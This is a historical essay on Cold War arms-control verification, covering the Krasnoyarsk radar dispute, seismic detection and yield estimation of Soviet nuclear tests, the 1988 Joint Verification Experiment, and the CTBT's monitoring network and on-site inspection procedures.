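In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States gave up the early-warning radars it was modernising at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Neither place is on the edge of American territory, so the Soviet complaint had some basis in the treaty's text. But the rule applied only to radars deployed "in the future", and the two sides disagreed on whether rebuilding an old station counted as deploying a new one. A violation at Thule or Fylingdales would not have made Krasnoyarsk legal.

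Moscow later asked for something else. The Reagan administration had reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests of mobile and space-based defences that used new technologies, such as lasers, and the Soviets wanted it to return to the traditional, stricter reading. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* records how the Soviet position moved:

| Date | Soviet position on the radar |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1983 | It tracks objects in space and is legal |
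| October 1985 | Construction will stop if the United States abandons Thule and Fylingdales |
| October 1987 | Construction stops, with no conditions |
| July 1988 | The equipment will go but the buildings will stay, if the United States accepts the strict reading |
| September 1988 | An international organisation will run the site as a space research centre |
| May 1989 | The whole radar will go, if the United States complies with the strict reading (a reported offer) |
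| September 1989 | The whole radar will go, with no conditions |

The United States publicly demanded complete dismantling throughout, but in private it was willing to help the Soviets save face. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested that the Soviets could dismantle the radar, salvage some of their investment for other uses and join the Americans in a statement about the treaty. One version of that statement would have expressed satisfaction with the treaty but no commitment to it. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the Americans were determined to make Moscow admit a major violation and Moscow was just as determined not to.

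In October 1989, a month after promising to dismantle the radar, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that while the Soviet Union was fighting to preserve the treaty, it had been building a station the size of the Egyptian pyramids that was "an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He did not drop the Soviet charges about U.S. radars in Greenland and England, and argued that dismantling the Soviet radar would give Moscow the legal and moral right to demand a clear answer about them (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

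In February 1990 the American government reported that demolition had not yet begun, though a large crane had reportedly reached the site. The United States wanted the Soviets to remove enough of the radar that rebuilding it would take as long as building a new one.

### Early detection and late compliance

Supporters of national technical means can fairly count Krasnoyarsk as a success. The satellite found the radar about four years before 1987, when American analysts expected it to start working. The buildings were still empty shells when the congressional team visited in 1987. The breach was also clear enough that both houses of Congress condemned it almost unanimously.

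The warning could have come earlier, however, since the Soviets had been building for several years before anyone noticed. Detecting one radar also doesn't show how much else the satellites missed. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* quotes the reconnaissance specialist Amrom Katz as saying, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". A ten-storey radar was hard to hide, though, and the treaty's negotiators had concentrated on large radars partly for that reason.

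Satellites were less reliable for finding out what went on inside buildings. The Defense Department had described a laser at Sary Shagan as "believed capable" of attacking satellites. In July 1989 the Soviets let in American visitors, who found a 20-kilowatt carbon-dioxide laser, about a hundredth as powerful as the largest American weapon laser. Satellites and other remote instruments had identified the building as an important laser site, but it took a visit to show that the laser was weak.

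Critics can point out that the Soviets kept building for four years after the Americans complained, and took six years to give in. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) had already predicted that an administration committed to arms control would be reluctant to give up a treaty over violations it could call minor. Even Reagan, who had little enthusiasm for the ABM Treaty, stayed in it, although many of his officials wanted to leave. A Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished in the autumn of 1988.

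Leaving the treaty would probably have made things worse. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* argues that if the United States had repudiated it, the Soviet Union would have had no reason to dismantle the radar. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to preserve the treaty to slow American work on space-based defences, and he wanted an agreement to cut long-range weapons, but the radar was an obstacle to both.

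His government was also more willing to settle smaller disputes. In 1987 the Americans complained about parts of old missile-defence radars near an electronics plant in Gomel. The Soviets offered an inspection that the treaty did not require and later destroyed the parts, even though Washington had publicly accused them of a violation before the inspectors arrived.

The satellites forced the Soviet Union to answer for the radar, but Gorbachev's interest in the treaty better explains why it gave way. American officials had promised in the 1970s to detect significant cheating in time to respond effectively. At Krasnoyarsk they had the time, but they mostly repeated their demand that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. They could wait because the radar was unfinished and poorly suited to missile defence. A finished radar that could direct interceptors would have forced them to choose much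 sooner between tolerating the violation and leaving the treaty.

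## Detecting nuclear tests from secret networks to joint experiments, 1947–1990

American and Soviet officials argued about the size of Soviet nuclear tests at the same time as they argued about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Satellites could photograph the radar, but they could not measure the yield of a bomb exploded deep underground. American analysts had to calculate the yield from the shaking of the ground thousands of kilometres away, and for years they used a formula that made Soviet explosions look much too large. Published research exposed the error, and in 1988 the two countries checked the yield estimates together at each other's test sites.

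### The secret network and the first underground test

In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the US Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army Air Forces, which were about to become the separate US Air Force, to detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. Two years later the filters on an American weather plane caught radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb. The Air Force added stations to detect the sound of explosions and ground tremors, many of them in other countries. It kept the network and its records secret, so university seismologists had little evidence of what a nuclear explosion looked like on their instruments.

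Some of this secrecy lasted for decades. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, reported in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the government still classified the constants in the equation its analysts used to estimate a test's explosive yield from the tremor it caused.

Underground tests made seismology far more important, because a deep enough explosion releases no radioactive dust. On 19 September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a lecture by an Italian seismologist who took part in later test-ban work, describes it as the first underground explosion to keep all its radioactive products in the ground. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, announced that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected Rainier. If that was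 true, a ban on underground tests would have been almost impossible to enforce.

After seismologists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording made in Alaska. The new figure was also unreliable, since the same recording showed many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours. Outsiders could challenge the claim only because they could see some of the evidence.

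Early in 1958 the White House asked the physicist Hans Bethe to lead a study of whether a test ban could be monitored. The group included Harold Brown, the future defense secretary, and officials from the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1958) sent their report to Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, on 27 March. According to Console, it concluded that 24 stations inside the Soviet Union could detect underground explosions of one or two kilotons.

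### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to work out how to monitor a test ban. They generally agreed that sound, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal a test in the atmosphere, and that sound waves in water would reveal one at sea. Seismic waves were the only evidence of a well-buried test.

The British delegation proposed a system of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismic sensors. It would correctly identify 90 per cent of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the other 10 per cent. Soviet experts expected about 20 such unidentified events a year, and the Americans about 100.

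These estimates imply 200 earthquakes of that size a year if the unidentified tenth came to 20, and 1,000 if it came to 100. They differed partly because nobody knew precisely how large a tremor a five-kiloton explosion would make. Earthquakes become roughly ten times more common with each one-unit step down in magnitude, the logarithmic scale on which seismologists measure tremors. If the signal from a five-kiloton shot was only 0.3 units smaller than expected, about twice as many earthquakes would resemble it (10^0.3 ≈ 2).

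The experts had worked out that relationship from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. Later in 1958 the United States carried out several more, in a series called Hardtack II. The results suggested that underground explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had estimated from Rainier. When the Americans brought the new data to the test-ban talks, the Soviet negotiators saw this as an attempt to reopen a settled report.

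In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter raised another worry by explaining how a large underground cavity could muffle a bomb. The pressure would spread over so much wall that the rock would barely move, an effect seismologists call decoupling. The Office of Technology Assessment later estimated that decoupling could weaken low-frequency signals by a factor of at most about 70, which would lower the seismic magnitude by more than 1.8 units.

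These doubts lay behind the bargaining over inspections and kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. Neither government built the Geneva network. Console thinks, from a comparison with networks built later, that it could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, instead of 4. Even so, governments would not have learned from it what caused each tremor, and they would still have needed inspectors.

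### Vela and the open network

American officials responded to the uncertainty by funding research. The Defense Department's Vela programme included satellites and a seismic branch, Vela Uniform, which turned seismology from a small academic field into a large one within a few years.

Vela also paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. In the early 1960s the US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed identical instruments at more than 100 stations in about 60 countries, though none in the Soviet Union. The survey copied the records onto film, which scientists anywhere could order. Because the instruments were the same, differences between two stations' records reflected the earth and the source of the tremor, not the equipment.

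The network served science as well as intelligence. In 1967, Lynn Sykes of Columbia University used its records to show that earthquakes on the ocean ridges moved as expected if the sea floor was spreading. Sykes later became one of the main critics of the American government's figures for Soviet tests. The Air Force kept its own network secret, but people outside the intelligence agencies could use the open one to make and publish estimates.

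In 1969, according to Console, seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, published a joint assessment through SIPRI. They judged that explosions of 10 kilotons or more would be easy to detect worldwide, that those of 1 to 10 kilotons would be detectable in most regions, and that smaller ones would be difficult to detect, especially if the tester used decoupling. They thought 50 to 100 good stations would be enough. In 1976 a Group of Scientific Experts began to plan the exchange of data that led to the International Monitoring System.

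### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Seismologists combine several methods to decide what caused a tremor, starting with where it happened. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, more than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep to be an explosion or in an implausible place for one. No country could drill deep enough to plant a bomb where deep earthquakes occur.

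For the rest, seismologists look at which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards on all sides, so the first waves to arrive, called P waves, should move the ground upwards at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the surrounding rock in some directions and pulling it in others, so some stations will record a downward first motion. A clear downward first motion therefore rules out a simple explosion.

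An upward first motion is much less conclusive, since all the stations with good records may lie in directions where an earthquake pushed the ground outward. In a small event, background trembling can also hide the first motion. The method therefore worked poorly for the small tests that had worried the negotiators.

The most successful method for telling explosions from earthquakes recorded at long distances compares two kinds of wave. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures P waves, which travel through the earth and shake the ground about once a second. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures slower waves that travel along the earth's surface and take about 20 seconds for each cycle. An explosion has a much smaller surface-wave magnitude than an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude, largely because an earthquake breaks rock over a wide area and takes longer, which produces more long, slow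 waves.

The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) compares a nuclear test in Nevada with an earthquake at nearby Yucca Mountain, both recorded by a station in Pasadena, California. On the local scale, which measures the quick vibrations, the explosion had a magnitude of 5.6 and the earthquake 5.7, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times larger.

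The 20-second waves are usually too weak to measure when the body-wave magnitude is below about 4 to 4.5. According to later formulas, an explosion in the hard rock of the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, reaches 4.5 at a little over one kiloton, while one in Nevada needs more than five kilotons. The comparison therefore worked for smaller explosions at the Soviet site than in Nevada.

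Large chemical explosions in mines and quarries are harder to distinguish from nuclear ones, because both push outwards. Engineers usually fire such charges in bursts about a fifth of a second apart, and this pattern can show up in the seismic record. But its absence does not prove that the explosion was nuclear. Industrial explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons occurred less than once a year, so they normally caused little confusion.

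A cheating country could also try to hide a test in the shaking from an earthquake. In one case a Norwegian station recorded a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union, and about a minute later the Soviets exploded half a kiloton at their Kazakhstan site. The earthquake hid the explosion on an ordinary record. But explosions produce more rapid vibrations, so the test became visible when analysts filtered out the slow ones. The country would also have had to keep a bomb ready until a suitable earthquake happened.

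The most serious way to evade detection was decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Under the later formula for Kazakhstan, a well-buried five-kiloton shot would register at about magnitude 5.0. Reducing its signal 70-fold would lower that to about 3.1, and monitors would have to distinguish it from many small earthquakes. The Office of Technology Assessment thought nobody could secretly build a cavity large and strong enough for a 10-kiloton explosion. Below that size, it said, a verifier would need stations inside the Soviet Union and rules on large chemical explosions.

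Seismologists disagreed about how small a test they could reliably detect. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that networks could monitor a total ban even against extreme efforts at evasion. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment found that experts' estimates of the lowest limit that could be monitored ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. Most thought that a good network inside the Soviet Union, with strict rules, could monitor a limit of about 5 kilotons. The experts disagreed partly about the instruments and partly about what Moscow would agree to.

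### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the two governments chose a limit that avoided most of these problems. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, which were too large for any state to disguise as earthquakes or hide in cavities.

The negotiators left the yield limit to their leaders. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), one negotiator's account, a limit that allowed one-megaton tests would have been hard to justify to other countries. The negotiator expected a figure between 100 and 300 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) compares the final limit of 150 kilotons to about ten Hiroshima bombs. The limit was a hundredth of the yield of Castle Bravo, the largest American test. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 3 July 1974, and the limit applied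 from 31 March 1976.

Verifiers now had to identify an explosion and also measure its yield accurately enough to tell 150 kilotons from, say, 250. Under the treaty's protocol, each side was to give the other geological data and the yields of two calibration shots for each distinct area of its test sites, so that the other could adjust its formulas for estimating yield.

But the protocol would take effect only when both countries ratified the treaty. The Senate did not approve ratification, in part because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, so the United States did not get the data that would have helped it do so. Both governments said they would respect the limit anyway. Some experts thought the data would have had limited value because nobody could have checked the yields Moscow reported.

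### Why the same bomb looks larger in Kazakhstan

American analysts had worked out their formula from explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves well. An explosion of the same yield therefore produces a larger body-wave magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada.

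Formulas that the National Research Council quotes from the Russian scientist Vitaly Adushkin make the difference easy to calculate. W is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10:

Nevada: mb = 0.86 × log W + 3.87

Semipalatinsk: mb = 0.77 × log W + 4.45

The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18. In Nevada, a 150-kiloton shot has a magnitude of 0.86 × 2.18 + 3.87, or about 5.74. At Semipalatinsk, it has a magnitude of 0.77 × 2.18 + 4.45, or about 6.13. An analyst who puts 6.13 into the Nevada formula gets a logarithm of (6.13 − 3.87) / 0.86, or about 2.63, and so estimates the yield at roughly 420 kilotons.

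| | Nevada | Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton shot | 3.87 | 4.45 |
| Magnitude of a 150-kiloton shot | 5.74 | 6.13 |
| Yield of that 150-kiloton shot by the Nevada formula | 150 kilotons | about 420 kilotons |

The uncorrected formula would therefore have overstated a perfectly legal Soviet test by about 2.8 times.

American scientists had demonstrated this bias by the early 1970s, in studies done inside the Defense Department and published with its permission. According to *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), the government refused to accept the conclusion until 1977, and then subtracted a correction that was too small, about 0.2 magnitude units. Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, was not a neutral source, since he had done some of the original research and had argued for at least 0.4. But the official figure also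 conflicted with evidence from other sources.

The choice mattered because the largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk had grown from magnitude 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 over the following years. Evernden and Marsh's version of the Nevada formula is log W = 1.25 × mb − 4.95. The table shows the yield it gives for a magnitude 6.2 test after different corrections.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Calculated yield |
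|---|---|
| None | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | about 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | about 175 kilotons |

With the official correction of 1977, such a test seemed to be more than twice the limit. With a correction of 0.45, it seemed only slightly above the limit, and small errors in the magnitude could explain the excess. Researchers can also get different yields from the same correction, because they used different sets of magnitudes and slightly different versions of the Nevada formula.

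Surface waves provided an independent check because they travel near the surface and mostly miss the hot rock below Nevada. Evernden and Marsh used one formula for hard rock anywhere, log W = 0.762 × Ms − 1, where W is the yield in kilotons and Ms is the surface-wave magnitude. It gives a 150-kiloton test a magnitude of about 4.2 in either country. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did.

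A second method used wave speed, because hot rock slows P waves as well as weakening them. Evernden estimated a correction of 0.45 from arrival times that the Soviets had published for years in their bulletins, including those for a station at Semipalatinsk.

The bias could also be checked against intelligence on Soviet warheads. American intelligence estimated that several new Soviet missiles of the mid-1970s carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the Soviets appeared to have tested almost nothing in that range, but to have carried out five tests of 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead. With a correction of 0.35, the same five tests came out at 400 to 500 kilotons. This argument assumes that the Soviets tested the warheads at full power and that the intelligence estimates were right.

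Scientific panels repeatedly advised the government to increase the correction, and it did so several times. But the official constants were secret, so outsiders could not see the calculation they were disputing. In 1986 the Columbia geophysicist Paul Richards told a House committee that the conclusion of Evernden's 1977 report was close to what the government had recently adopted. Officials censored his testimony before releasing it, and Evernden and Marsh had to guess at some of the missing words.

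### Did the Soviet Union cheat?

The Reagan administration told Congress in March 1987 that several Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty. The best argument was the rise in seismic magnitude from 5.8 to 6.2. If the Soviets had tested up to the limit for the first two years, the larger tests that followed must have exceeded it.

But the Soviets may not have tested up to the limit in those years. The site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and Moscow might have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site. Sykes and his colleagues calculated the yields of the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986, using a correction of 0.35. P waves alone gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Including surface waves where possible lowered the average to 150.

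This result was less independent than it looks, because they had chosen the correction of 0.35 to make the two kinds of wave agree. If the surface waves were misleading, the yield estimates would be wrong too. Underground explosions can release stress already stored in the rock, which distorts surface waves, and some experts had thought this affected the large Soviet tests. By 1987, according to Evernden and Marsh, most experts accepted that there was no evidence that it had.

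Their own figures were less favourable to Moscow, averaging about 175 kilotons for the largest tests even with a correction of 0.45. They thought seismological details would probably explain the excess over 150 kilotons, and that the Soviets would have gained no technical advantage from the higher yield. The lack of advantage would mean that a breach of this size had little military value, but not that the tests were legal.

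Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. A weapons laboratory had little to gain from that conclusion, so its judgment deserves more weight than that of researchers who wanted a stricter test ban.

With a correction lower than 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it when analysts applied the same method to them. If a country tests exactly at the limit, random errors alone should put about half of its measured yields above it.

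American officials often described the accuracy of seismic estimates as "a factor of two". This meant that if the best estimate was 150 kilotons, the true yield would be between 75 and 300 in 95 cases out of 100. A government still could not safely cheat by testing at 300, because it could not know in advance whether the error would make a particular test look smaller or larger.

Random errors also shrink when analysts combine independent measurements. If each has an uncertainty factor F, then n of them together have:

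combined factor = F^(1/√n)

Combining three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. By the same rule, an average over ten tests would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.25. Ten tests at 200 kilotons would average a third over the 150-kiloton limit, so analysts could probably tell them from ten tests at the limit.

The rule doesn't help with an error that affects every measurement in the same way, such as one caused by a formula that assumes the wrong rock. This bias therefore mattered much more than the scatter in individual estimates. To remove it, analysts needed to know the yield of at least one Soviet explosion from a source other than seismology.

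### Measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration wanted to measure every large Soviet test on site, and proposed using a method called CORRTEX for all tests above 50 kilotons. Engineers drill a second hole, typically about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb, and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave from the explosion moves outwards, it crushes and short-circuits the cable, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the working part gets shorter. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the engineers can calculate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock. For a 150-kiloton explosion in granite, the shock wave slows to near its final speed within about a hundredth of a second.

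According to Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, such methods are more intrusive than seismic ones. Foreign crews and equipment have to be at the site for every test, and the host has to announce each test beforehand. The shape of the bomb's container can also distort the shock wave, so the two sides need to agree on rules for the experiment. CORRTEX also cannot detect a secret test somewhere else.

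The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismic methods could match this at Semipalatinsk if calibrated. CORRTEX would therefore be most useful if the two countries used it once or twice to measure calibration shots, after which foreign crews would not need to be on site. The office also observed that the accuracy policymakers considered adequate seemed to have changed with the appeal of particular monitoring systems.

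Private scientists had already gained access to the area near the Soviet site. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Under it, American and Soviet scientists would jointly run three seismic stations near each country's main test site, and the data would be openly available. A University of California team set up the first stations around Semipalatinsk.

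The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and resumed in February 1987, so at first there were no nuclear explosions to record. The scientists instead recorded chemical explosions whose size the Soviets disclosed. One, equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT, showed up clearly on instruments 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time. The experiment showed how well seismic waves travelled through the region and that Moscow would accept American instruments close to its main test site. It could not, by itself, establish the yield of any past nuclear test.

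In July 1987 Soviet officials proposed that American scientists measure a Soviet test with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments, and that Soviet scientists do the same for an American test in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment reported the argument that a government that had exceeded the limit would never have made this offer. Calibration would improve estimates of its earlier tests as well as its future ones, and so could expose past cheating.

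In January 1988, American and Soviet teams visited each other's test sites to prepare for the Joint Verification Experiment. The governments agreed that each would set off one explosion of between 100 and 150 kilotons. The American test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Kearsarge was the explosion in the Pasadena comparison with the Yucca Mountain earthquake.

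The Soviet shot provided the first direct check on the seismic formulas for Semipalatinsk. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield at 113 kilotons from its body waves and surface waves, using calibration curves that predated the explosion. A separate group estimated 112 kilotons from P waves alone. By the formulas above, a 113-kiloton shot at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 6.03. The uncorrected Nevada formula would have given a yield of about 325 kilotons for that magnitude. The National Research Council judged that the two tests had validated the existing formulas for both sites, and called this one of the triumphs of the American research and monitoring community.

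Measuring one explosion was not enough to calibrate a whole test site. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1989) compared recordings from an array in Norway with yields that Soviet scientists had made available. He found that the relationship between body-wave magnitude and yield differed between the north-eastern and south-western parts of the Shagan River area, where the Soviets carried out their largest tests. Another estimate suggests a difference of 0.07 magnitude units, which would change the calculated yield by a little over 20 per cent. That is small compared with the old threefold error, but it could still affect whether a test was judged to be above 150 kilotons.

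In June 1990 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It allowed each side to measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons with cables at the site or with seismic stations in the other's country. Inspectors could also examine the rock before a test above 35 kilotons. The protocol thus included both the on-site measurements the Reagan administration had wanted and the stations inside the Soviet Union that seismologists had recommended. The Senate then approved the treaty, which entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it and seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

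## The test-ban treaty's shared network and the place of national intelligence

The 1990 protocol let two governments measure each other's explosions. A ban on all tests would have to cover every country, and most countries had neither reconnaissance satellites nor a seismic network. If verification depended on national technical means, they would have to rely on American or Soviet claims about who had cheated. Starting in 1976, scientists from both blocs designed an alternative network that would send its records to every member. It became the International Monitoring System (IMS) of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The treaty's negotiators also had to decide whether a state could use evidence from its own satellites and sensors to demand an inspection.

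### Three trials of a shared network

Seismologists had advised the disarmament talks in Geneva since 1958, but only in occasional meetings. After one in July 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at the Swedish Defense Research Establishment, concluded that such meetings would produce nothing concrete, according to Console. They wanted a continuing group with a clear mandate from governments. In March 1976, Sweden submitted papers on monitoring a test ban, and on 22 July the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts.

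The group had to choose a worldwide network from stations that countries already had or planned, and specify the communications to link them and the centres that would locate and identify seismic events. Its mandate did not cover whether to ban tests, which helps explain how American, Soviet and, by 1986, Chinese experts could work together for years before governments began to negotiate the treaty.

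The first trial, in 1984, tested whether countries could exchange readings in a common format. Analysts at each station examined the day's records by eye and noted when each wave arrived and how strongly the ground moved. National centres put these readings into standard bulletins and sent them by telex over the World Meteorological Organization's communication system. A 1970s telex line carried 80 bits a second, so it could carry less than a megabyte a day (80 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.9 million bits). That was enough for lists of readings, but other countries had to trust the analysts who made them.

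In the second trial, in 1991, countries sent the records themselves by satellite, at 3.1 megabytes a day. Data centres in Stockholm, Washington, Canberra and Moscow took part. Having four centres meant that no single host could control the data, but their analysts might produce four different lists of events.

The third trial used a single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia, to collect, process and distribute data in real time. It began continuous operation in January 1995 with seismic data only, and had in effect become the working system by February 2000, when the treaty's own centre in Vienna took over.

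Console gives no detection limits for the trials, which mainly tested whether countries could share and process data. The group's changes after each trial suggest what it learned. It moved from readings to full records after the first, and from four centres to one after the second. The network now carries 36 gigabytes a day, more than 11,000 times as much as in 1991.

Formal negotiations began only in January 1994, after the UN General Assembly voted unanimously in November 1993 to have the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the body that had set up the experts' group, negotiate a total ban (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). The experts kept meeting alongside the diplomats, and a Conference on Disarmament document list includes a March 1995 report on their fortieth session.

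The five recognised nuclear powers settled important points about verification among themselves. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the preamble became one of the few parts that other countries still hoped to influence. The conference required consensus, but the talks ended on 9 August 1996 without it. The General Assembly adopted the treaty instead on 10 September, and 71 states signed it on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

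### From sensor to bulletin

The treaty's protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, lists the stations by country. The table compares the numbers of stations planned with the numbers certified by the end of 2025, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is preparing to carry out the treaty.

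| Type of station | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Waves in the ground, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
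| Total | | 321 | 293 |

The seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can locate an explosion, but only radioactive material shows that it was nuclear. Sixteen laboratories support the radionuclide stations that detect it. A well-buried bomb may trap its particles while some gases escape, so gas detectors matter most for underground tests. The protocol requires gas detectors at 40 stations, and 26 had certified ones at the end of 2025.

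Each host country owns and operates its stations, so a government that had tested a bomb could try to alter its own records. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009), a paper for the London verification research group VERTIC, describes two safeguards. The stations attach an authentication signature to their data at the source, and most events of interest would register at several stations, usually in different countries.

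Computers at the International Data Centre in Vienna group signals from different stations into events and publish automatic lists one, four and six hours after the signals are recorded. Analysts then check the events and issue a reviewed bulletin. The centre also screens out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary industrial blasts, using criteria cautious enough that a nuclear explosion should not be screened out. Radionuclide results usually reach the centre 48 hours after the day's measurement ends. Governments can then use the centre's software to look for a seismic event that might have produced the radioactive material.

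Governments receive the reviewed and screened bulletins without any finding that someone has broken the treaty. Under the protocol, the bulletins are "without prejudice to final judgements" about what an event was, and those judgements belong to states. *Article IV*, the American government's commentary on the treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that the treaty organisation's staff may not state any conclusion about whether a country has complied. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, by contrast, must report non-compliance to the agency's head.

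This keeps the staff out of political disputes and gives governments less reason to attack the data. But a small country may lack the experts it needs to judge an ambiguous record. Coxhead and Jepsen estimated that in 2009 the system reported about 100 events a day that might need further investigation. States can set up national data centres to analyse these events, and the Vienna centre will help a government analyse a particular event for free. Any member can see the resulting analysis, but it counts as the work of the government that asked for it. Two governments can read the same record differently, and nobody has the authority to settle the disagreement.

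### Inspection by vote

A bulletin may leave doubt about what happened. Britain has argued that no known remote method can prove beyond doubt that an underground event was a nuclear explosion. The treaty therefore allows any member to request an inspection of the site of a suspicious event. The treaty text published by the CTBTO and the American commentary set out the timetable.

| Deadline | Step |
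|---|---|
| 2 hours after the request | The Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff, acknowledges it |
| 6 hours | The Director-General informs the country to be inspected |
| 24 hours | All other members receive the request |
| 72 hours after the Director-General asks for an explanation | The accused country must reply |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council decides |
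| 25 days after approval | The inspectors send a progress report |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

The process is fast because some of the evidence soon disappears. An underground explosion causes small aftershocks as its cavity collapses, and these die away quickly, as do some of the radioactive traces. Some negotiators wanted the accused country to explain itself, and the Director-General to report on its explanation, before the Council could vote. Others thought this would give the evidence time to disappear. They compromised by letting the explanation and the Council's decision proceed in parallel, so the Council considers any explanation it has received but does not wait for a formal report.

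The Executive Council has 51 members, and at least 30 must vote in favour of an inspection. Twenty-two members can therefore block one by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. The requesting country and the accused may take part in the discussion but may not vote. After the progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it. Drilling requires a majority in favour.

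The team may have up to 40 people at a time, none of them citizens of the requesting or the inspected country. It may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across. Coxhead and Jepsen expected inspectors to begin with aerial and ground observation, radiation surveys and instruments that detect aftershocks. The inspectors would then search a few smaller places for a buried cavity, using radar, magnetic and other geophysical measurements. Radioactive samples drilled from the cavity would be the best evidence.

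The inspected country can protect secrets that have nothing to do with testing. It may cover equipment and limit radiation detectors to the types of radiation relevant to a nuclear explosion. It may also declare restricted sites of up to four square kilometres each, with a combined area of up to 50 square kilometres, or five per cent of the largest possible inspection area. Inspectors can set up instruments at the edge of a restricted site, and some may enter if they show that they cannot finish the job from outside.

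These restrictions and the penalties for abuse address part of the old Soviet objection that inspectors were spies. If the Council decides that a country has misused its right to request inspections, it can suspend that right for a time.

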